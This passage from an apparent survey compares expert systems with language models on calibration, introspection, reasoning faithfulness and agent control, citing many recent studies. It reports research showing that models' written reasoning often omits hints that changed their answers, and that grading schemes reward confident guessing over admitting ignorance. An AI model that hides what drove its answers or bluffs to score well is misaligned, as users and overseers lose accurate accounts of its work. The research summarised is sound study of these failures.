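A recent experiment with satisfiability solvers partly supports each of them. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), language-model agents repeatedly rewrote whole solvers, tested each version for correctness and speed, and used the results to plan the next. Their best solvers beat the winners of the 2025 competition, although the agents had received feedback only on the 2024 problems. This is the kind of automated discovery that Sutton recommends, applied to the procedures that control a search. However, the agents started from five solvers that people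 had entered in 2024.

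## Confidence and knowledge limits in language models

MYCIN's builders had to find a certainty number for every rule, usually by asking an expert. A language model has no such rules, but researchers can measure its confidence in an answer in three ways.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to use its token probabilities. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If a question has options A to D and the model gives "B" a probability of 0.8, that number can serve as its confidence in B. This takes no extra computation, but *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often hide these probabilities from users. The probabilities are also hard to interpret for open-ended questions, because a model may split its probability between different wordings of the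 same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president."

Another method measures agreement between repeated answers. The user asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens, and if eight answers identify the battery as the cause, the confidence is 0.8. This takes ten times the computation. The answers also come from the same weights, so an error learned in training can appear in all of them. Treating them as independent evidence would repeat MYCIN's mistake of counting one stain result twice.

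The user can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the model generates the number as text, and it may not match the other two measures.

### Ten questions and three programs

Certainty factors were hard to check for calibration because they mixed probability with how dangerous a disease was. A confidence stated as a probability is easier to check. Suppose three programs each answer ten questions and get seven right.

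| Program | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 100% on five (all right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.12 |
| C | 95% on all ten | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Researchers calculate calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence, taking the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both measures. For program B, the five certain answers add nothing to the Brier score, the two right answers at 40 percent add 0.36 each, and the three wrong ones add 0.16 each. The total is 1.2 over ten questions, which gives a score of 0.12.

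Programs A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's numbers help a user decide which answers to check.

### What models could assess in 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model's token probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as long as the options were labelled with letters and the model saw them all before answering.

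*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why calibration tends to emerge without being programmed in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. If the model gave its likelier outputs too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its training error, so training tends to remove the bias. This is an improvement on certainty factors, which had no comparable correction.

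However, when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above," both accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and the largest model avoided the new option even when given examples of its use. A model can choose among four options by comparing them, but to reject them all it has to judge each one separately. Expert systems were similarly better at ranking the diagnoses they had than at recognizing that none of them fit.

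Kadavath and colleagues also had models answer open questions and then judge whether their answers were true. Without examples, the models mostly gave probabilities near 50 percent. Their judgments improved with examples and, on short answers, also after they saw five of their own attempts at the question. With this help, answers that the largest model rated above 50 percent were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

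In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. The training target for each trivia question was the share of the model's 30 answers that were right. They then measured how often the model gave a higher score to a question it usually got right than to one it usually got wrong, where chance is 0.5. The result was 0.86 on new trivia questions. On tasks it had not trained on, it was 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.61 for story completion. Adding story completion to the training raised the latter to 0.85.

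The predictor's probabilities were often badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. It may also have learned which questions are hard for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's.

### Stated confidence in newer models

Most of those results came from models trained only to predict text. Developers then train such models further to make them useful assistants, often by rewarding answers that people prefer, and this can distort their probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single adjustment, which spread the probabilities more evenly, largely fixed the problem in their models. Users of commercial systems usually can't make that adjustment, so recent tests have focused on the confidence that models state in words.

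ConfidenceBench consists of 200 multiple-choice questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote and kept private so that no model could have trained on them. It has 50 questions each on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts nobody could work out, such as the color of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times. Guessing at random and always stating 25 percent confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

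Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it was one of Google's newer models. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but did no better at the high setting (0.121).

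One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. One person's score is too little evidence to rank models against people, but it shows that the best stated confidence was useful. On the unknowable questions, most models correctly stated about 25 percent confidence in their answers. They were right much more often than that, so the wrong options may have been easier to rule out than the researchers intended.

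Tests on medical questions allow a closer comparison with MYCIN. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 exam questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error (0.060), followed by GPT-5 (0.063), and GPT-4o had the highest (0.127). Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy, at 90.4 percent, but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. The average error was about three times as large for questions about social and preventive medicine as for questions about skin, so a single figure for all of medicine can mislead a doctor in a particular specialty.

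A model that always states 80 percent confidence but is right 90 percent of the time is too cautious, and its calibration error is 0.10. An error of 0.10 therefore doesn't imply at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten decisions, contrary to Boie and colleagues' interpretation.

Small models are much worse than larger ones at stating how confident they should be. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones considerably better than their stated confidence does.

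The information can therefore be in the model without reaching the user. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers examined activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A weighted sum of these gave a well-calibrated estimate of whether the answer was right. The model's stated confidence depended on an almost completely different combination of activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Unrelated directions among thousands of activations are usually close to perpendicular, so this shows that the model represents the two separately, though they can still agree. Calibration improved when the researchers read the internal estimate and adjusted the activations so that the stated confidence matched it.

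A trained language model can contain information about its own limits that nobody programmed into it, yet output a confidence number that makes little use of that information. MYCIN did not have this problem, because the certainty factor it printed was the one it had used in its calculations.

Answering questions also does not reliably improve a model's confidence estimates. In an experiment from *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, people and several models judged their performance on factual questions before and after answering. People and one model, Claude Haiku, were better calibrated afterward, but the other models were worse calibrated.

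### Questions that have no right answer

Good average calibration can hide failures on unusual cases, which were the main weakness of expert systems. MetaMedQA, published by Griot and colleagues in 2025, tests for such failures in medicine and is the closest successor to the MYCIN evaluations. The MYCIN team used real meningitis cases, all within the program's field, whereas MetaMedQA deliberately includes questions that a model should not answer in the usual way. Some concern fictional concepts, some are malformed, and others have altered answer options, according to the review *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026).

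The original study argued that language models lack the metacognition that reliable medical reasoning needs. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) then tested two OpenAI models on the same 1,373 questions and measured several abilities separately.

| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
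| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Recognized that the right option was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognized that the question was unanswerable | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 did much better on every measure, so the claim that such models lack metacognition is too strong. However, GPT-4.1-nano is both smaller and older, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from newer training methods.

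GPT-5.5 also had nearly the same calibration error as the best models in Boie and colleagues' test, yet it missed about a third of the questions with no right option and 44 percent of the unanswerable ones. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was high. McCarthy found the same failure when he gave MYCIN a patient with cholera. The case looks ordinary, so the program gives an ordinary answer. The newer model avoids this failure much more often, but a doctor still can't rely on it to flag such cases.

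Questions about made-up terms show when models fail to check whether they know something. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names to create more than 60,000 plausible terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis," and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models either whether a term existed or what it meant. The table shows how often models neither expressed doubt nor declined to answer.

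| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what the term means |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |

A web search found matches for 4.6 percent of the terms, so some may be real, but removing those matches did not change the findings. Models that declined to answer most often also tended to decline more questions about real terms, so a low failure rate can partly reflect general caution.

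Gemini 3.6 Flash can usually detect that a term is made up, but it often doesn't check when a question assumes the term exists. It can make the "if it were true, I would know it" inference that Collins and colleagues built into SCHOLAR, but does so inconsistently. In the cholera case, MYCIN had no representation of fluid loss, whereas Gemini has useful information and often fails to use it.

Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses in which a model had declined to explain the term, and 17 percent of them still contained a false claim about something related.

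### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that such answers are a predictable result of how developers train and grade models. Their argument has two parts.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. A model can learn a spelling rule from examples and apply it to new words, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations appearing exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

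A model can still avoid false answers by saying "I don't know." The bound applies to models that reproduce the patterns of their training text with calibrated probabilities.

The second part explains why models don't say "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for that answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance whenever p is above 0.

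They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. When t is 0.75, the paper's formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although the paper prints 2.

| Chance that the guess is right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a 3-point penalty |
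|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

"I don't know" scores 0 under both schemes. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right should guess under the first and decline under the second.

The arithmetic is correct and shows that the incentive exists. But developers train models on more than benchmark scores, so the arithmetic can't establish how much of the guessing the incentive causes. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave useful confidence ratings on ConfidenceBench despite years of benchmarks that rewarded guessing. However, that test required a numerical rating and scored it, while most users just ask a question.

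Expert systems did not have this problem. The car-repair program halts when no rule matches, and nothing rewards it for naming a part anyway. Its wrong answers come from gaps in its rules, while a language model may also give wrong answers because its training scored answering higher than admitting ignorance.

### Can a model detect its own internal states?

When a model describes its own thinking, it may only be imitating how people write about theirs. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing a model's thinking and checking whether its description changed too. For example, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations on text in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control text to get a pattern for "all capitals." Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

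Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time when it was injected at the most effective strength and place in the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models tested reported one. The successful reports came immediately, before the injected concept had affected any text the model could have inferred it from.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread," into the model's response and asked whether the word was intentional. The model labeled it an accident, but labeled it intentional when Lindsey also injected the "bread" pattern into the model's earlier activations. Its answer therefore depended partly on those activations, not only on the text.

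Other researchers have questioned what the detection test measures. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on large open models, which could detect something unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify it. Hearsay-II's check for stalled progress could likewise detect trouble but not its cause. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections, but asks whether they represent their own state or just react to an irregularity.

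An injection may also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). Trials without an injection can't reveal that bias. A better control is to inject a concept and ask an unrelated question whose answer is no. This objection is strong against tests that count only yes and no answers, but a bias toward yes doesn't explain how Lindsey's models named the right concept.

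Training affects how well a model detects injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) found that detection worked across varied prompts without false positives, and worked best when the model was in its trained role as an assistant. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites a model that detected 95.5 percent of injections after being trained specifically for the task. Such training may teach the model one skill without giving it a general view of its own processing.

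This ability is new because no programmer specified what Claude should be able to detect. TEIRESIAS could read MYCIN's rules only because people had stored them in a readable format. Claude's access to its internal states is partial and unreliable. The experiments used artificial disturbances, so they do not show that a model can detect an ordinary mistake in its own reasoning.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

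Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning affects the answer, because the model generates each new token from the text so far, but it may omit other influences on the answer. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question, finding cases where the hint changed the answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

In a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints that had influenced its answers 39 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8 percent for the same model. The later study's hints were more explicit, more kinds of statement counted as an acknowledgment, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in between. The rate depends on the test, but even at the higher figure, about one in four influenced answers came with reasoning that never mentioned the hint.

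*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models that write out their reasoning are significantly more likely than those that don't to mention the cues that influenced their answers. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which newer models such as GPT-5 could describe how they had weighed the factors in a decision about as well as people can, while the older GPT-4o could not.

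When asked "why", a rule-based program printed the rule it was actually using, though this answer could be unhelpful. A language model can write a better explanation in plainer English, but that explanation may omit what changed the answer. This failure is new, and the older programs were more trustworthy in this respect.

The style of a model's reasoning gives little warning of errors either. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 192,000 pieces of written reasoning from 18 models with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning became incoherent and they commented more on what they did and didn't know, but the models' reasoning stayed highly coherent. The car-repair program poses the same problem for a reader, because its advice to replace the starter motor on a car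 with a seized engine looks the same as its good advice.

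## Control of reasoning in language models and agents

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. It runs its network once for each token, and each run takes roughly the same amount of computation however hard the question is, so the model can spend more computation on a problem only by writing more tokens. When it writes "wait" and rechecks a sum, it is exercising control in Nelson and Narens's sense, but in the same stream of text as the sum.

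*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* draws an analogy between language models and production rules. A production rule gives one possible way to change a string of symbols, while a language model gives a probability for every possible addition to a text. The builder of a rule-based program can read and edit the policy that chooses among matching rules. A language model usually samples the next token from its probabilities, and whatever determines when a token such as "wait" becomes likely is spread across the model's weights.

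### Learning when to stop

Reasoning models backtrack and check their work without being programmed to, and researchers often attribute these habits to reinforcement learning. In a common version, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, a program checks only the final answers, and training makes the more successful solutions more likely. If solutions that include a recheck end in the right answer more often, rechecking becomes more common.

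Training that rewards only right answers does not discourage needless checks. Developers can add a penalty for length. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.01, so a 3,000-token recheck carries a penalty of 0.03. If the recheck raises the chance of being right from 90 to 95 percent, it gains 0.05 points on average, and training favors it. If the chance rises only from 98 to 99 percent, the gain is 0.01, and training discourages it. This is Russell and Wefald's value of computation, except that the model learns a habit from many problems instead of calculating the value of each step.

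*Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of controlling the length of reasoning. The table gives the results for a 14-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems and on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Method | Grade-school: right | Grade-school: tokens | Competition: right | Competition: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 94.2% | 2,129 | 64.4% | 11,099 |
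| Further reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 95.3% | 2,120 | 65.8% | 13,504 |
| Reinforcement learning with a length penalty | 94.7% | 775 | 55.0% | 7,950 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards early answers (S-GRPO) | 96.2% | 724 | 64.4% | 6,712 |
| Stopping imposed from outside (DEER) | 93.3% | 982 | 70.0% | 10,335 |
| Meta-R1 Pro | 96.2% | 717 | 70.0% | 8,020 |

The unmodified model overthinks easy problems. After training with S-GRPO, it used a third as many tokens on the grade-school problems and got slightly more of them right. There was less to cut on the competition problems. S-GRPO saved 40 percent of the tokens without losing accuracy, but the length penalty seems to have removed useful reasoning as well.

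DEER requires no training. It prompts the model for a trial answer at points where the model is about to change direction, and stops the reasoning if that answer has a high enough probability. The method therefore depends on how well that probability reflects whether the answer is correct. On average over three benchmarks, DEER raised the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter model from 84.0 to 84.9 percent but lowered that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 87.4 to 82.9 percent.

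### A small model supervising a larger one

Meta-R1 puts a separate meta level on top of a reasoning model, following Nelson and Narens. The meta level is a much smaller language model, with 1.5 billion parameters in the basic version and 3 billion in Meta-R1 Pro. It works in three stages.

1. **Planning.** The small model lists what the problem gives, what it asks for and any constraints. It then rates the problem easy, medium or hard. The rating determines how the large model should reason (at length, in brief notes or not at all) and how many steps it may take.
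2. **Monitoring.** As the large model writes, a program counts certain words in each stretch of text. Many uses of "let" and "assume" trigger a check for factual errors, such as a miscalculation or a misapplied theorem. Many uses of "wait" and "alternatively" trigger a check for loops, stalled progress and constant changes of approach. If neither check has run for a while, both run anyway. When the small model finds an error, the program inserts its advice into the large model's text by giving each word of the advice a probability of 1.
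3. **Stopping.** If the large model uses up its steps, the program inserts a sentence stating that it has finished thinking, and the model has to answer.

The regular checks matter because, unlike Soar's impasses, they do not depend on any sign of trouble.

Meta-R1 beats existing methods by up to 27.3 percent, according to the abstract. This figure matches Meta-R1 Pro's relative gain over the length penalty on the competition problems (70.0 against 55.0). The average gain over the unmodified models across the three benchmarks was 0.9 to 3.6 percent. On the competition, Meta-R1 Pro led the unmodified 14-billion-parameter model by fewer than two problems out of 30.

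The abstract also puts token use at 15.7 to 32.7 percent of the usual amount, which conflicts with the results. Dong and colleagues report in the results that Meta-R1 cut token use by 24.2 to 32.7 percent on average, so it used 67 to 76 percent of the usual amount. The lowest share on any single benchmark was 32 percent, on the grade-school problems.

These are useful savings, but methods without a separate meta level came close. S-GRPO averaged 84.7 percent with 3,194 tokens, while Meta-R1 Pro averaged 87.0 percent with 3,941. Soft Thinking lets the model reason with blends of several possible tokens. With the larger model, it averaged 89.2 percent and used about 3 percent more tokens than Meta-R1 Pro, which averaged 89.5 percent.

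Dong and colleagues also removed each stage in turn, a test that Meta-AQUA and MIDCA lacked. Removing monitoring lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on the grade-school problems and 0.7 points on a harder set, and reduced token use by about 5 percent. Removing either planning or forced stopping hardly changed accuracy but raised token use on the grade-school problems by about 40 percent. So most of the token savings came from setting and enforcing a budget, and most of the small gain in accuracy came from monitoring. A bigger supervisor did not help much. When the 14-billion-parameter model did the reasoning, increasing the supervisor from 3 to 7 billion parameters raised token use by 14.4 percent with no gain in accuracy.

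Laird and colleagues proposed the opposite design, in which the same mechanisms handle both reasoning and the control of reasoning. An ordinary reasoning model is closer to their proposal, since it uses the same network to write a calculation and to write "wait" when it reconsiders that calculation. Meta-R1's narrow lead over Soft Thinking gives little reason to prefer a separate module.

### When models check their work

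Li and colleagues examined the control this training produces by comparing model and human reasoning on the same problems. They used GPT-4.1 to label each text for 28 elements of reasoning, such as verifying a step, backtracking or managing goals. Models used every element that people used, but at different times.

People and models attempted 30 problems, ranging from story problems with one right answer to open-ended case analyses. People spent 25 percent of their reasoning on monitoring and control when they got a problem wrong, and 17 percent when they got it right. For models, this share did not differ significantly, but they checked individual steps 71 percent less and evaluated overall progress 44 percent less before wrong answers.

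The drop does not prove that less checking caused the errors. Models also checked less on open-ended problems, where there is no calculation to redo, so the drop may partly reflect which problems they got wrong. But the pattern is what one would expect from training on problems with checkable answers. On open-ended problems, people paid more attention to their goals and the limits of their knowledge than on well-defined ones, while models paid less.

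Models also tended to start solving a problem before identifying its relevant features. On problems that called for a diagnosis and a solution, 45 percent of their reasoning began by drawing inferences from the given facts. The most successful reasoning identified the relevant features first, a step for which NEOMYCIN had a written strategy.

Li and colleagues then gave models such a strategy. They worked out the typical order of elements in successful reasoning for each type of problem, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into instructions, and put the instructions before the problem. Fifteen models tried 50 problems of each type, half of which they had previously got wrong.

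| Models | Change in accuracy, all problems | Change on open-ended problems |
|---|---|---|
| Five strongest | +5.3 points | +9.7 points |
| Five in the middle | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Five weakest | −3.6 | +0.8 |

The strongest models could evidently follow a better order of work than the one they used by default. However, some of the gain on open-ended problems may come from answers that more closely resembled those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the instructions. These problems have no official answer, so the grader compared each response with one written by that same model. The strongest models also gained 5.9 points on well-structured problems, where this objection is much weaker.

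### A blackboard for searching files

Some developers of agents, language models that can run code or search the web, have returned to explicit designs. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a blackboard system for questions whose answers lie somewhere in a large collection of data files. One of the paper's questions concerned patients' ages and a protein measurement called the APP-Z score.

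1. Before any question arrives, a language model sorts the files into groups by name. Each group gets its own file agent, which looks at some of the files and works out how to load and process them.
2. The main agent receives the question and posts a description of the data it needs on the blackboard. It does not address any particular agent.
3. Every file agent reads the request and decides whether its files can help. Those that can reply with file locations, loading code and advice on preparing the data. They reply on a separate board that only the main agent reads, so they cannot influence each other.
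4. The main agent uses the replies to write a program. For this question, it took the ages from one spreadsheet and the APP-Z scores from another, and got the correct answer, 60.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same agents with central coordination: the main agent chose a file agent by name and gave it a task. That version used a general measure of protein abundance from a different spreadsheet and answered 74.

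The table shows the average success rate over three benchmarks. It includes two simpler methods, one that put all the files into a single prompt and the other that retrieved the five files most similar to the question.

| Language model | All files in the prompt | Five most similar files | Central coordinator | Blackboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 1.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
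| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.7% | 18.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 4.1% | 23.0% | 27.6% | 31.4% |

The blackboard did best with all four models, which is better evidence than a good result with only one. It cost about 1.8 times as much per question as the coordinator but took about the same time, because the file agents worked in parallel. Salemi and colleagues did not compare the two at equal cost. Giving the coordinator a second attempt at each question might have closed some of the gap.

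The system keeps Hearsay-II's shared store but drops the scheduler, which BB1 had elaborated. Each file agent decides whether to act, so the main agent does not need information about what each one holds. This works because the file agents only offer information and seldom interfere with each other. The approach would suit Hearsay-II's task less well, because every action in that task created more candidates for the others to process. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system that keeps central control, with a language model that reads the blackboard and picks which agent acts next. One of the agents looks for contradictions among the messages.

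### Soar with a language model to consult

*CogRec*, the film and product recommender that consults a language model at impasses, is the most direct attempt to reuse Soar's design, because it runs Soar itself. In one example, a user likes science fiction and dystopian films. One rule suggests *Dune* because of its genre, and another suggests *The Godfather* because of its rating. Nothing ranks the two, so Soar reaches a tie. A program turns working memory into a prompt that gives the user's tastes and viewing history, the two candidates and the reason for the tie. The language model must then choose one film and give numbered reasons.

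Another program turns those reasons into a rule. When the model recommended *Blade Runner 2049* to a user who liked cyberpunk, the resulting rule was roughly:

*If the user prefers a genre, and a candidate belongs to that genre, then propose selecting that candidate.*

The rule replaces the specific film and genre with variables, as Soar's own chunks do. But the rule, as printed in simplified form, only proposes a candidate and does not rank it above others. If two candidates are cyberpunk films, the rule proposes both, and Soar could reach another tie. The rule also turns a judgment about one user's deeper tastes into a general claim about genres.

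On a standard set of film ratings, CogRec's top ten recommendations included the correct film 31.2 percent of the time, compared with 29.0 percent for the language model alone (DeepSeek-V3) and 5.1 percent for Soar alone. The comparison with Soar alone is unfair to Soar, which had about 20 handwritten rules and could not learn, while CogRec started with about 500 rules generated by the language model. Disabling chunking was the more informative test, and it lowered CogRec's performance to close to that of the language model alone. With chunking on, CogRec also queried the model less often as it gained experience.

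Such experiments are still rare. *NL2GenSym* (2025), which has one language model write Soar rules and another criticize them after Soar has run them, reports that proposals for combining language models with Soar lack solid experimental support. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* compared ten older architectures with 42 recent systems and found that many of the recent systems had rebuilt parts of the old designs, often independently. It found no recent system that combined distinct types of impasse, a separate workspace for resolving each impasse, and storage of the solution as a rule. CogRec, which was not among the 42, appears to have much of this combination, but only for recommendations.

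### Whether the utility problem returns

PRODIGY discarded learned rules that took more time to check than they saved. Agents that collect notes, skills and tools face a similar trade-off, but the overhead arises in different places.

An agent usually finds a stored item by similarity. A small network turns the request and each item into lists of numbers, and the program picks the items whose lists are closest to the request's. Each comparison takes the same short time, whatever the item contains. The largest collection that Salemi and colleagues used had 1,556 files. With 1,024 numbers per file, comparing a request with all of them takes about 1.6 million multiplications, a tiny fraction of the work of running a language model, and this number grows in proportion to the number of files. Soar's general chunk for a ten-step route alone needed almost as many partial matches, and each further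 step multiplied the number of matches by about four.

Retrieval by similarity therefore avoids the time older systems spent matching rules, but it can return the wrong material. A rule applies only if its conditions hold, whereas a similarity search for five files returns five even if none is relevant, and the model then has to read them. The questions in this experiment needed 1.6 files on average, so at least three of the five were usually irrelevant.

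Similarity search also missed many of the right files. Salemi and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 1 on whether its final program used the correct files, penalizing both missing and wrong ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, similarity search scored 0.247, the coordinator 0.513 and the blackboard 0.561. Similarity search's score depended heavily on the subject. It was 0.92 on archaeology, nearly as high as the blackboard's, but only 0.03 on one of the other benchmarks. The researchers note that such searches are known to handle tables and specialist data poorly.

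The blackboard avoids this problem by having a language model judge every request for every group of files. This is a new kind of matching, and it takes much more computation than comparing lists of numbers. The computation also grows with the number of agents, though more slowly than the number of files if each agent can cover a larger group.

The blackboard's advantage over the coordinator tended to grow with the size of the collection. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gain was 70 percent on a benchmark with 145 files. Salemi and colleagues report a gain of 211 percent on the 1,556 astronomy files, but the success rates were 17.95 percent for the blackboard and 8.47 percent for the coordinator, which is a gain of 112 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gains were zero on the smaller collection and 13 percent on the larger one. The collections also differed in subject and difficulty, so the trend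 may not be due to size. A direct test of size would keep the agent and tasks the same while adding irrelevant files to the agent's store.

Even a relevant item can take more tokens to read than it saves. Suppose an agent retrieves a 500-token note for each of 100 tasks. If the note saves 8,000 tokens of work on five of them and none on the rest, the agent uses 50,000 tokens reading the note to save 40,000. Retrieving it more selectively would solve the problem, but the agent would have to predict when the note will help.

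Advice can also disrupt the reasoning it is meant to improve. Li and colleagues gave models instructions drawn from successful reasoning on the same type of problem, but these lowered the accuracy of DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the smallest models, by 13.1 points. They suggest that following a plan while solving a problem is demanding in itself. Learned clauses sometimes misdirected the search in satisfiability solvers in a similar way.

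CogRec measured only the benefit of its learned rules, which reduced the number of calls to the language model. It did not measure how long Soar took to match the growing set of rules. Soar's history suggests that a few badly formed rules would slow matching more than many ordinary ones.

### What takes the place of an impasse

Soar reaches an impasse when its preferences don't determine which option to choose. A language model has no such state, because it always computes a probability distribution from which it can draw the next token. When several continuations are about equally likely, it picks one at random. Soar also picks randomly between tied options, but only after it has created a subgoal and failed to find a difference between them. Evenly spread probabilities are also an unreliable sign that a language model is having difficulty, since the options may differ only in wording.

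The software around a model can supply clearer signals. In the blackboard system, code that fails produces an error message, and a request may get no replies. Both signals indicate to the main agent roughly what is missing, much as an impasse does. Some of the 42 systems in the review request help from a person when their uncertainty is too high. But the review found none that used its uncertainty to decide how much computation to use, when to interrupt a task and when to stop.

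It is less clear whether models notice from their own reasoning that they are stuck. Words such as "wait" suggest that they sometimes do. On problems with a standard procedure, Li and colleagues found that backtracking was associated with failure, which is what we would expect if models backtracked when they were stuck. But on the 30 problems that people also attempted, backtracking was more common in the models' correct reasoning than in their incorrect reasoning (0.34, compared with 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 2 and adjusted for length). For people, it was slightly more common in incorrect reasoning (0.23, compared with 0.20).

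Liu and colleagues list loops, in which a model repeats a flawed step, as a recognized type of reasoning failure. They also cite work showing that a model can reinforce an error by reflecting on its own answer. A model may write "wait" on every pass through a loop, so the word does not show that it has detected the loop. Meta-R1's program checks for loops when such words appear frequently.

Most of this evidence comes from fairly small open models, and the best systems of late 2026 are far more capable. Li and colleagues mention one that proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up." A system that never abandoned a failing approach would be unlikely to find such a proof. But we cannot tell from the proof whether the models recognized their dead ends or ran so many attempts in parallel that they didn't need to.

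Liu and colleagues quote a definition that suggests a better test. The conditions of a task change so that keeping the old strategy would make results worse, and the model has to change its strategy. Anderson and colleagues tested their learner on the grid this way when they swapped the rewards without warning. Researchers could change a rule partway through a language model's task and count how many times the model fails before it tries a different strategy.
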